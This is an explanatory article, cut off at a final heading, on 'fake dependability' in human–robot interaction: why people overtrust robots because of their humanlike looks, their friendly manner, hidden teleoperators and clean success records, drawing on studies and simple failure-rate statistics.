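# Trust in robots and fake dependability: why an unreliable robot can seem safe

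## What is fake dependability?

Fake dependability is dependability that a person wrongly believes a robot has. For example, a person may stand too close to a robot because they wrongly think it has noticed them, or stop checking its work because they wrongly think it never drops a part. Roboticists introduced the term to the field of human–robot interaction in 2006, when they were planning for robots that would leave fenced factory cells and work within arm's reach of people.

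Suppose a worker shares a bench with a humanoid robot that has a head, a torso and two arms. The robot is sorting parts, and the worker needs a box beside its elbow. She sees its head facing her and reaches past its arm. This would be reasonable with a human colleague, who could usually see her hand out of the corner of an eye and would hold still. But the robot's head can face her while its cameras don't cover the area near its elbow. In that case, the arm swings back on its next cycle without stopping for her hand.

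The gap can be large on real robots. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, put the human field of view at over 180 degrees and that of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, at 54.4 degrees from side to side. One metre from its camera, Pepper sees a strip only about a metre wide. The researchers had 41 people at their university build a model aeroplane with a Pepper and guess whether the robot could see the part or tool they needed next. When nothing marked the edges of the camera's view, 66% guessed right. In a group this small, that does not clearly show that they did better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 on average. About half of them said they had experience with robots.

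Some of the wrong guesses may have gone the other way, since a participant could also rule out an object that the camera did cover. No one risked injury by guessing wrong about a screwdriver, either. But the worker at the bench is making the same sort of guess, and she could be hurt even if she is right about what the camera covers. To protect her, the software also has to recognise a hand in the image and the controller has to stop the arm in time, and the direction of the robot's head doesn't show whether either will happen.

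### Where the term comes from

The phrase "fake dependability" goes back to *Safe and Dependable Physical Human-Robot Interaction in Anthropic Domains* (Alami, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2006), a survey written for a robotics workshop. "Anthropic domains" are the places where people already live and work. The survey came out of PHRIDOM, a European project that mapped the research on robots in such places. It also set out the plans of PHRIDOM's successor, PHRIENDS, which was to develop components for robots that share space with people and touch them. Industrial robots traditionally had rigid bodies for accuracy and relied on active control for safety. Alami and colleagues wanted robots to have bodies that are safe by construction and to rely on their controllers for performance.

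Their remark about fake dependability concerns the user's mental model, which is the user's understanding of how a robot perceives, decides and acts, used to predict what it will do. A humanoid's posture, or a body shaped like an animal's, suggests that the robot is aware of its surroundings. Posture and awareness go together in people and animals, but not necessarily in robots, because a designer can give a robot a head and put the sensors somewhere else, or leave them out. The user then believes the robot is dependable because of its shape, and experience only partly corrects the mental model.

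The correction would be partial. A worker who takes hundreds of parts from a robot learns roughly how often it fumbles, but she may never learn what it does when a hand comes in from the side, because nobody has yet reached in at the wrong moment.

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanoid Factors* that human-like looks and movement lead people to attribute intent and understanding to humanoids, and to expect human-like responses that the robots may not be capable of. In an earlier position paper, *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) argue that if a robot co-worker has a head and eyes, people will expect it to look towards a source of danger as a warning. If so, people could wrongly assume they are safe because a robot whose gaze does not work that way is facing elsewhere. This prediction is based on how people read each other,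 not on experiments testing how a robot's appearance affects expectations.

In 2008, four of the 18 authors published a journal article from the same project, *An atlas of physical human-robot interaction* (De Santis, Siciliano and colleagues, 2008). Its abstract repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the 2006 survey's abstract that acknowledges "cognitive" issues in how people perceive robots and then turns to the physical ones. Neither abstract mentions fake dependability or mental models. Fake dependability seems to have been an aside in a programme about mechanics and control. By then, psychologists and engineers who studied automation had already developed most of the vocabulary needed to describe it.

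### Dependability, safety and reliability

To call some dependability fake, one needs an account of the real thing. The usual definition comes from computer engineering, and Eder and colleagues apply it to robots: dependability is "the ability to deliver a service that can justifiably be trusted". "Justifiably" does the work here. A robot does not become dependable because people trust it. The standard account gives dependability five attributes:

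- **Safety:** the robot injures nobody nearby, in normal operation or when something fails.
- **Reliability:** it completes its task correctly, time after time.
- **Availability:** it is ready to work when someone needs it.
- **Integrity:** nobody has improperly altered its software or settings.
- **Maintainability:** technicians can repair and update it.

Eder and colleagues add predictability, which fits a little awkwardly with the rest because how predictable a robot is depends partly on who is trying to predict it.

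Fake dependability mostly involves safety and reliability, and a robot can have either one without the other. A robot that never moves is very safe but does no work. An arm can pick ten thousand parts without missing one and then crush a hand in its path, because picking parts does not require it to detect hands. Making a robot safer can also make it less reliable. If engineers make an arm stop whenever anything comes near, it will hurt fewer people but finish fewer jobs. Stopping is not always safe, either. A fixed arm can brake and hold its position, but a two-legged robot that stops balancing can fall on someone beside it.

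Factories used to avoid the problem by relying on a fence for safety and on the robot only for performance. As Eder and colleagues describe it, engineers confined the robot to a closed workplace and showed that the isolation worked, which was usually much easier than showing that the robot itself was safe. A worker outside the fence needed to know only that the gate was shut, not what the robot could perceive. Without the fence, safety depends on the robot and the layout of the shared task, and the worker's guesses about the robot can affect whether she gets hurt.

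A robot's reliability and its safety around people may depend on different sensors and different software. A worker watches how reliably the robot does its job all day, but she hardly ever sees what it does when something goes wrong near a person, so she may be tempted to infer that it is safe because it is reliable. That inference makes more sense with a careful human colleague, whose good work and concern for other people's safety plausibly have a common source.

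### Trust and reliance

Fake dependability concerns what people believe about a robot. Researchers have separate words for the attitude that results from this belief and the behaviour that follows, though they don't use these words consistently.

John Lee and Katrina See, in a 2004 review of research on automation, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, lists this among the most common definitions in the literature on robots and autonomous systems. Because the definition requires vulnerability, a visitor who watches a robot through thick glass has little occasion to trust it.

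Reliance is the behaviour of leaving something to the robot, for example by following its advice or not checking its work. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's dependability, and overreliance is relying on the robot when it is not dependable enough to justify doing so. In 1997, writing about automation in general, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats misuse and disuse as overreliance and underreliance.

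At the bench, the worker's belief that the robot has noticed her hand is fake dependability. Her readiness to risk her hand because of that belief is overtrust, and the reach itself is overreliance. Each usually leads to the next, but not always. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people also rely on machines to save time or effort. A worker who is behind on her quota might reach past a robot that she thinks is dangerous. Her mental model is already accurate, so correcting it wouldn't help her, though a slower line might. Another worker could overtrust a robot for years without being harmed because a barrier stops him from acting on that trust.

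Not everyone distinguishes trust from reliance. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) finds no consensus on what trust means in human–robot interaction, and quotes a prevalent definition of trust as reliance on others not to harm one's wellbeing. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers also measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people go along with a machine's predictions. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because an experimenter who sees a participant follow a robot down a corridor has observed reliance and can only infer trust. The participant might have followed out of politeness or curiosity.

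Aroyo and colleagues quote a definition of overtrust by Alan Wagner and co-workers, in which a person misjudges a risk by underestimating the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. Imagine a robot arm that malfunctions once in 10,000 cycles and runs 2,000 cycles a shift, so it malfunctions about once every five shifts. A worker may know this rate and still think that a malfunction means a dropped part, when it can mean a broken wrist. She knows how reliable the robot is but overestimates how safe it is, and showing her more accurate failure rates would not correct that.

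Complacency is closely related to overtrust. Aroyo and colleagues describe complacency as a lapse in vigilance, whereas a person who overtrusts a system actively assumes that it can do more than it can. The two are probably often hard to tell apart in practice, because in both cases the person has stopped monitoring the system.

Lee and See's remedy was calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes two more of their terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If an update cuts a robot's error rate from 30% to 1% and a user's trust barely changes, the resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or situation, such as trusting the robot's grip but not its vision, or trusting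 it only in daylight. Someone with moderate trust in everything a robot does might look well calibrated on average, yet be far too relaxed near its moving arm and too doubtful of its ability to count screws. A human shape probably makes specificity harder, because it encourages people to judge the robot as a whole, as if it were a person.

Calibrating trust can mean raising it or lowering it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for strategies that can do both, rather than efforts only to increase it. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), too little trust reduces efficiency and too much compromises safety. Too little trust can also be unsafe, since a carer who distrusts a good lifting robot and lifts the patient by hand can injure her back.

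### Real and believed dependability

A robot can be dependable or not, and its user can believe that it is or not, which gives four combinations.

| | The robot is dependable | The robot is not dependable |
|---|---|---|
| **The user believes it is** | Justified trust: a welding arm stops whenever someone opens the gate of its cell, and workers go in through the gate. | Fake dependability: a humanoid's head faces a worker, who reaches past an arm that no sensor guards. |
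| **The user believes it is not** | Unwarranted doubt: a light arm stops at the slightest touch, and a worker refuses to share a bench with it. | Justified caution: a prototype walks unsteadily, and its engineers keep everyone out of the area where it could fall. |

The prototype may well fail more often than the humanoid at the bench and still hurt fewer people, because everyone near it expects it to fall. Anyone trying to prevent injuries therefore needs to know more than a robot's failure rate. The table simplifies dependability, which comes in degrees and varies by task. A worker who is right about a robot's reliability but wrong about its safety also belongs in two of the table's boxes.

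Much of the discussion is about overtrust, but roboticists have also long worried about unwarranted doubt, the opposite error to fake dependability. Eder and colleagues describe dependability assurance as partly a subjective condition of a system's users. In their example, a system has no flaws and never causes harm, but its users may never use it if they cannot be assured of this beforehand.

Making a robot safer or easier to understand does not automatically make people feel safer near it. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot called HERB used "legible" motion, which helps an observer recognise the robot's goal early. People worked out the goal in 33% less time, but their perceived safety, meaning how safe they felt regardless of the physical risk, did not improve.

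A human shape does not always reassure people either. For *Robots in the City* (2026), researchers asked 25 Korean-speaking respondents how safe streets seemed with various robots in them, and 15 explained what had mattered most to them. One man in his thirties had seen on YouTube that a humanoid moves "like a seizure" when it falls. A man in his twenties thought a delivery robot was unlikely to injure anyone but said he would not feel safe meeting a humanoid in the middle of the night. A woman in her thirties was uneasy because she could not tell what the humanoid was for.

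These are only a few comments, but they do not fit well with the 2006 argument that a human form makes a robot seem more dependable than it is. The setting may explain some of the difference, since a humanoid sorting parts at a bench has an obvious job, unlike one standing in a dark street. The same person might also have both reactions, believing that a humanoid is aware of them and fearing it for that reason.

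The fear may also be reasonable, because humanoids are heavy and do fall. The man who had watched the videos might be showing unwarranted doubt or justified caution, and we can't tell which from his feelings. We would need to know how often the robot falls and what happens to a person standing next to it.

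## How do a robot's looks and manner shape what people expect of it?

People start to form a mental model of a robot as soon as they see it, usually before they know how often it drops a part or falls over. Until then, they rely on what they know about things it resembles. A four-legged robot reminds them of a dog, a bare arm bolted to a table looks like a machine tool, and a robot with a head and two hands reminds them of a person.

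Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as awareness or intention, to something that isn't human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish it from humanlikeness, which is how far a robot's designers have made it mimic people. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, but a robot's design doesn't determine which human qualities people will attribute to it. In one of Phillips and de Visser's examples, a robot with eyes moves away when someone approaches. One observer may think the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making way. An observer who knows how robots are built may suspect that it doesn't use the eyes to see.

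### Why people borrow from what they know about people

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) presents a widely cited theory of anthropomorphism with three factors, one about knowledge and two about motives.

The knowledge factor, "elicited agent knowledge", is what a person already knows about beings that act, which is mostly knowledge about humans. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of this research, describes applying this knowledge to something unfamiliar as ordinary induction, the same kind people use to guess what others are thinking. The knowledge comes readily to mind because everyone knows what being a person is like and has spent years watching other people. Features such as eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger the process, according to *are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article about Epley's research.

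The two motives affect how hard people look for a human explanation. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* describes sociality motivation as the desire for social connection, which can lead people to invent a connection when they can't find one. Effectance motivation is the need to understand and control their surroundings. Effectance probably matters more at the workbench. A worker who reaches past a robot's arm all day needs some way to predict what it will do, and it takes little effort to assume that the robot can see her.

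The expectations people carry over from humans to robots are sometimes right. People often glance towards an object just before they reach for it, and engineers can build a robot that does the same. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* finds that eyes that anticipate a robot's movement help direct people's attention. A worker who treats such eyes as human eyes will be right about where the arm is going next, but she could be wrong to assume that the robot sees her.

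### Inferring abilities nobody has seen

Malle, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that a robot's gaze can mislead people in the same way as its posture. A simple algorithm can make a robot's head follow a speaker's gaze without any understanding of what the speaker wants.

People also infer abilities they have seen no sign of. If a robot does something difficult, Malle and colleagues expect people to assume that it can also do the easier things a human would have to master first. People will also tend to assume that a robot with one skill has the others that usually accompany that skill in humans. But a robot may say "Hi, how are you?" and be unable to answer the same question. Another may be able to tutor a child but not to recognise that the child is choking on a toy.

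A robot arm at a workbench can thread a small nut onto a bolt using a force sensor in its wrist and a program that stores the bolt's position, with no means of detecting a hand in the way. A person who can do the same task can almost always see the hand, so a worker may assume the robot can too. The more delicate the work, the more likely the worker may be to make that assumption.

Different features also seem to suggest different abilities. Malle and colleagues cite research in which a torso, arms and fingers led people to expect that a robot could perceive, learn, act and communicate. Facial and surface features, such as eyelashes, skin and clothing, led them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong. If this carries over to factories, removing a humanoid's face might do less than hoped to weaken the belief that it notices people, because the arms it needs also encourage that belief.

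People base some of these inferences on very slight features. In a 2006 experiment by Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler, a humanoid robot gave people health advice. A male voice made the robot seem more knowledgeable, and a short chin made it seem more sociable. People who had either impression were more willing to take the advice, even though the length of a robot's chin has no bearing on the quality of its advice.

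Malle and colleagues doubt that explanations can do much against this. They argue that a robot's behaviour sets off a chain of inferences that people have practised countless times on each other, so someone can know what a robot lacks and still react as if it had it. They also say that people's reactions vary with factors such as expertise and loneliness, and change as they get to know a robot. The argument in their chapter rests on other people's experiments. It makes fake dependability seem likely, but they don't say how often it occurs or how large the error is.

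### Fluent speech

A person who explains a job clearly usually knows how to do it, so people may wrongly assume the same of a robot that speaks well. *Ick bin een Berlina* reports that even a robot's proficiency in a dialect affects how people rate its competence and trustworthiness.

When many talking robots played back stored sentences, a robot could greet people without being able to answer the same greeting. A robot connected to a current language model, a program that learns to produce language from large amounts of text, can answer the greeting and then discuss the torque limits of its own joints. Good conversation is now much better evidence that a robot can process what people tell it, but it is still poor evidence that the robot's arm will stop when a hand is in the way. A worker who has just talked sensibly with a robot about the danger of trapped fingers could easily assume that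 it is watching out for her fingers.

People also can't tell from a conversation what kind of software produced it. In *Hidden Scarecrows*, Mott and Williams showed 200 people online short videos of a robot refusing unethical commands, such as a request to help someone cheat at a task. They then asked an open question about what else people would want to know if they were judging the robot in real life. Many assumed the robot had learned from data and wanted to know what it had been trained on. Many others assumed a programmer had given it rules or a database of replies, and a few realised it could be either. One asked whether the robot was "simply programmed or an AI".

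These assumptions lead to different expectations about failure. Mott and Williams point out that someone who doesn't realise a robot's words come from a language model may not watch for factual errors. A robot that chooses from a fixed list of actions may puzzle people who don't know this when it ignores a change of subject. The study was about how a robot should word a refusal, and the assumptions turned up in the free-text answers, so it shows that people's mental models vary a good deal, but not whether those who assumed a language model trusted the robot more or less.

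### The attentive robot dog

A robot's manner can also affect how much people trust its abilities when they have just watched it fail. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) test this most directly in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, a paper for the 2026 conference on human–robot interaction. They use "cognitive trust" to mean the belief that a robot is reliable and can do its task accurately, in contrast to affective trust, which is closer to feeling that the robot cares.

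Eighty undergraduates each worked with a Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot dog. The researchers had hidden ten cubes in an outdoor area 30 metres square. Five carried symbols that helped decipher a two-word code. The student and the dog took turns looking for the cubes, and when the dog found one, it stood beside it and spun on the spot.

Manor and colleagues varied the dog's competence and attentiveness, which gave four groups. The competent dog found cubes that helped with the code, while the incompetent dog found only one useful cube and otherwise found useless ones or none. The attentive dog followed the student during the student's turns, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

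The students then took a reasoning test with the same dog, made up of nine visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one missing and four possible answers. The dog walked to an answer and stood next to it before the student chose. The dog was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong on five of the harder ones. Nobody told the students how they or the dog were doing. The researchers counted how often each student picked the same wrong answer as the dog.

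Before both tasks, a researcher warned the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. Those who followed an incompetent dog had also just seen it fail repeatedly at the search.

The effect of the dog's competence on how many wrong answers students followed depended on its attentiveness, a significant interaction (F(1,76) = 4.61, p = 0.035). Neither competence nor attentiveness had a significant effect by itself. Among students with an incompetent dog, those whose dog had been attentive followed more of its wrong answers than those whose dog had ignored them. This difference was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). The researchers used Scheffé's test, which is strict, but different responses from a few students could still have moved the result to either side of the threshold.

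The same interaction was clearer in the questionnaire ratings of cognitive trust (F(1,76) = 12.96, p < 0.001), which also showed the difference between the attentive and inattentive incompetent dogs (p < 0.001). Based on the F values, the interaction accounts for about 15% of the variation in these ratings after excluding the separate effects of competence and attentiveness, compared with about 6% for following wrong answers. Attentiveness had a larger overall effect on the ratings (F = 34.04) than competence did (F = 6.76), although the ratings were supposed to be about the dog's ability.

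The interviews followed the same pattern. Nearly all the students talked about trust in the dog's ability, and the researchers sorted their comments into high and low trust.

| Students who expressed high trust in the dog's ability | Attentive dog | Inattentive dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent dog** | 72% | 68% |
| **Incompetent dog** | 68% | 30% |

The students had noticed the failures. Across attentive and inattentive dogs, they rated the competent ones 7.03 out of 9 for competence and the incompetent ones 5.5. Some in the group with the attentive, incompetent dog excused its mistakes because they made mistakes themselves. Others were impressed by its social skills and took them as a sign of more general ability. "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is," one woman said, and concluded that you could definitely rely on it. They were inferring an unseen ability, solving abstract puzzles,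 from a visible one, following someone around a yard.

Manor and colleagues found no significant difference between the attentive, incompetent dog and the two competent ones, but with 80 people in four groups they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The later puzzles were hard, so students may also have reached some of the dog's wrong answers on their own. Random assignment should have spread these coincidences evenly, so they don't explain the difference between groups, but they do inflate the count of how often people followed the dog. Little depended on the answers, and a student who goes along with a friendly robot on a puzzle might not do so when a wrong answer could injure her.

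Competence may not raise emotional trust in the way that friendliness raises trust in a robot's ability. *Trust Interplay*, by Manor, Parush and Erel, describes an earlier experiment in which 30 students were given similar puzzles next to a small robot shaped like a desk lamp. After each puzzle, a screen showed whether the robot's answer had been right. Of the ten students whose robot was always right, seven said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten whose robot was mostly wrong. Only one of the 30 said they would trust the robot to be there for them and support them. The robot's competence raised trust in its ability but barely affected emotional trust, whereas the dog's friendliness raised both. The groups were very small, but the experiment also suggests that people pay attention to accuracy when they have little else to judge a robot by and are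 shown whether its answers are right.

Manor and colleagues see their result mostly as good news for designers. They suggest that a robotic arm in a warehouse could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully towards a worker, which might preserve her trust even if the arm makes occasional errors. This is also close to a description of how to produce fake dependability. Keeping her trust may be worth it if the errors are harmless and rare. But the gestures would work just as well if the errors were dangerous, and then it would be useful for her to lose trust.

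### Operators out of sight

The dog seemed attentive because a researcher inside the building, hidden from the students, was controlling it remotely. This researcher had been watching the woman in the interview when she felt that the dog had sensed her.

In what researchers call the Wizard-of-Oz method, an operator watches the participant, decides what a capable robot would do and triggers the action, so the robot seems to notice things and respond sensibly. The method is justified because it lets researchers study how people would react to a robot before anyone can build it, and it keeps the robot's behaviour consistent. But the participant credits the robot with the operator's eyesight and judgement, the same abilities a worker at a bench needs a robot to have when her hand is near its arm.

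Malle and colleagues count the remote control of robots in laboratory studies as a form of misleading design. They consider the resulting misperceptions rarely harmful in themselves, but think they add to inflated expectations outside the laboratory, particularly because researchers don't always explain afterwards how the robot worked. Remote control is also common in robots people meet elsewhere. According to Mott and Williams, many social robots are completely teleoperated, meaning a person controls everything they do from a distance.

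Demonstrations of humanoids can also mislead people about what a robot can do on its own. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid for the home. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it and reported that she had not seen it do anything autonomously, because a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. Her readers knew about the operator, but someone who came across a silent clip of Neo loading a dishwasher would see a robot that can recognise a glass, pick it up without breaking it and find a place for it. If that viewer later buys a robot that works without an operator, it may not match the expectations they formed from the clip.

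In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues tested how telling people about a robot's operator affects their trust in the robot. They invited 33 people to a house in Hatfield that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, where a Pepper robot asked for their help feeding a friend's cat. An operator controlled Pepper in every session. The researchers told 16 people that the robot was autonomous. They told the other 17 that it was remotely controlled, showed them the control room, and had the operator come out to adjust the robot before each task.

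Knowing that an operator controlled Pepper made little difference to how people treated or rated it. When Pepper asked to see an identification document, 13 of the 16 people who thought it was autonomous showed one, as did 12 of the 17 who knew about the operator. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they filled the cat's bowl, played Sudoku with the robot, asked it for help or danced with it, or in how reliable, capable and ethical they rated it. Only their ratings of its sincerity differed significantly, at 6.36 among those who thought it was autonomous and 5.16 among those who knew about the operator (p = 0.038).

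Even that may be chance. Fallahi and colleagues compared the groups on five behaviours, four kinds of trust and three social impressions. If the twelve comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, there would still be about a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The people who knew about the operator also happened to be more conscientious. But the "autonomous" robot scored somewhat higher on all four kinds of trust, and a study with 33 people could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. It's also unclear which group should have trusted the robot more, because people who know that a competent human is controlling a robot have good reason to trust it to recognise a cat's bowl.

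Describing how a robot makes its judgements can have a subtler effect. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) had 118 people join a simulated security patrol with a robot that reported whether it had found a threat in each of 24 street scenes. They told half the participants that the robot relied on physical measurements, such as weapon-sensor readings, and the other half that it relied on psychological cues, such as facial expressions. In both groups, people trusted the robot more when its verdict fitted visible signs of danger, such as broken windows.

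Several measures of people's existing attitudes to robots and automation predicted trust better when the robot was described as reading psychological cues. Lin and colleagues think this description changed people's mental model, so that they judged the robot less as an advanced tool and more as a teammate. If so, a sentence in a product description could change which sort of borrowed knowledge a buyer applies to a robot, and two buyers who read the same sentence could trust the robot to quite different degrees.

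### Human features that do not raise trust

The evidence so far mostly supports the worry, raised in 2006, that a humanlike or animal-like manner makes a robot seem more dependable than it is. Evidence from industrial robots supports it less strongly.

In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, Roesler and Onnasch expected human-like features to raise trust in an industrial arm. A Sawyer, a one-armed robot with a display screen, handed boxes of Lego bricks to 44 people, who assembled the bricks. For half the participants, the screen showed moving eyes and the instructions introduced the robot as a colleague called Tom. For the others, the screen showed the manufacturer's logo and the instructions described the robot as a tool and gave its technical specifications. The robot moved the same way for both groups.

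People rated Tom less reliable than the plain version, at 74% on average against 83%. They also tended to trust Tom less overall, at 72% against 80%, though this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The design showed no effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about safety, movement and the gripper, or on the time people spent assembling and checking the parts.

Other studies have also failed to find a benefit. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* describes an experiment in which 65 people played an assembly game in a virtual factory with either a mechanical-looking robot or a human-like one. Trust rose in both groups as people played, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two designs. *Human-robot interaction* describes a study of how robots' looks affect anticipated trust, in which people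 judged a robot without a face and then one with a face. Of the 37 who had trusted the faceless robot, 20 became distrustful or unsure. But 52% of those who had been unsure said they would trust the robot with a face, so an average over all the participants would have hidden both changes.

Overall, human-like design seems to make people respond better to robots. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled the results of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect. The features helped most consistently with social robots, but had no positive effect on perceived safety or on how well people performed their tasks.

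That average is hard to apply to any particular machine. Phillips and de Visser point out that researchers have applied the label "humanlike" to robots that share few features, and that it often remains unclear whether an effect comes from the design or from what people attribute to the robot. In the experiment with Tom, participants did not rate the version with eyes as noticeably more human-like than the one with a logo. The experiment may show that decorating an industrial arm makes it look less like a serious tool. We can infer little from it about a humanoid with a head, a torso and two hands, which almost anyone would see as human-like.

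Trusting a robot more is also different from having a less accurate mental model of it. Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, had 51 people solve a puzzle with a Panda robot arm, which pointed to the disks they should move. Some participants read that the robot was a colleague called Paul, with human characteristics, and others read that it was a tool with the model name PR-5. The arm had no added eyes. Participants who read about Paul did not report significantly higher general trust or perceived reliability than the others, either before or after the robot made a mistake.

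But people who had worked with Paul thought they understood better how the robot worked. They rated its transparency at 3.02 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.59 for PR-5 (p = 0.011), although both groups had the same robot and saw it make the same kinds of movement. Roesler suggests that the human description reduced people's uncertainty by giving them familiar knowledge to draw on, but warns that it could also give them a wrong idea of how the robot works.

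The sample was smaller than planned, and participants did not rate Paul as more human-like when asked directly, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds up, the worker at the bench might feel sure that she knows what the robot will do when she reaches past its arm, even though she isn't especially impressed by it. A survey of her general trust in the robot might show nothing unusual.

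## Why does a run of successes persuade people too much?

A robot's appearance matters most when people have little other evidence about it. After a few weeks of working with it, they also have its record, which is much better evidence. But people tend to conclude more from a good record than it supports, and they check the robot less as the record reassures them more.

### A cat, a feeding robot and four weeks away

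In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving a beloved cat at home with a feeding robot. Most were students or had an academic background, and their average age was about 26. The cat could go two and a half days without food. For each imagined day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to another village to check whether the robot had fed the cat. If it hadn't, they could ask relatives to help.

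The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. Anyone who went to the jungle on all three days lost the cat.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average trust (0 to 10)** | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| **Average number of checks** | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Sixty-four of the 110 cats died. A slightly smaller share of people with a real pet at home lost their cat (51%, against 63% of the others), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Checking every other day, or about 3.5 times a week, was enough to keep the cat alive. On average, people checked about that often in the first week but much less often by the third.

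Participants saw the result of a feeding only on the days they drove to check. By the end of the third week, the average participant had seen the robot succeed about eight times, not 21. Most of the rise in trust came in the first week, after about three checks. People may also have counted the days they spent in the jungle as successes, although they could infer only that the cat had not starved on those days.

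Ullrich and colleagues also varied what people knew beforehand. Half the participants saw a video of the robot preparing the food properly, and half saw it go wrong. Separately, half read enthusiastic customer reviews and half read disappointed ones. The video made a large difference at first. Trust before the trip was 6.5 after the good demonstration and 3.5 after the bad one, but a week later it was 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews had a smaller initial effect (5.3 against 4.7), which had disappeared by the end of the first week.

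Neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that people largely ignored both and relied on their own experience. That may be slightly too strong. The effect of the reviews on checking just missed significance (F(1,106) = 3.84), and 64% of cats died after the good video compared with 52% after the bad one, a gap that might have been significant in a larger study. Still, after a week, people who had watched the robot botch a meal trusted it almost as much as the others did.

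The cat was imaginary, and people might check more often if a real one could starve. Participants rated the robot as only moderately realistic, at 3.8 out of 7, though they also said they had behaved much as they would in real life. Every participant's robot also had the same flawless start, which is a more serious problem. Without a comparison group whose robot made occasional early mistakes, we can't tell how much of the fall in checking came from the clean record and how much from boredom with the driving video. Trust ratings also rose, so boredom is unlikely to explain the entire fall.

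It is also unclear how many of the 64 trusted the robot too much. Ullrich and colleagues define overtrust as using a system beyond what it can do, whatever the user believes, which is closer to overreliance. Some participants may have had doubts and gone to the jungle anyway. Their decision turned out badly, but whether it was unreasonable depends on how strongly a few flawless weeks suggest that a robot is reliable.

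### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot has handed the worker at the bench 300 parts without dropping one. Assume for now that it fails with the same probability *p* at every handover, and that one handover doesn't affect the next. The probability of 300 successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If the failure rate *p* were high, 300 flawless handovers in a row would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* successes and no failures. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

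A 1% failure rate would be terrible for a robot that hands over parts all day. The record only just rules out a rate that high, and it provides very little evidence of how far below 1% the true rate is.

| True failure rate | Workers out of 100 who see no failure in 300 handovers | Failures to expect in 100,000 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 300 | 37 | 333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74 | 100 |
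| 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 10 |

If a robot's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, about 74 workers out of 100 will see no failures, compared with 97 if the rate is 1 in 10,000. A worker who has seen no failures can hardly tell which robot she has, although one will fail ten times as often as the other over the coming years.

Her colleagues could help her, because 100 workers have together seen 30,000 handovers, which should include about 30 failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Other people's reports therefore contain the information that one person's record lacks, but people in the cat experiment seem to have ignored such reports. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people carry this habit over from dealing with each other. Ignoring gossip about a colleague who has always treated you well can be sensible, because that colleague may treat you differently from others. But a robot that fails in 1 of 1,000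 handovers probably fails at the same rate with everyone.

Demonstrating a low failure rate takes a very long time. To get the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, a worker would need to see 30,000 flawless handovers, or 100 shifts at 300 a shift. A rate of 1 in a million might be a more suitable target if failure means a crushed hand, but nobody could establish it by watching the robot, because three million flawless handovers would take about 40 years of work.

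### Updating a belief

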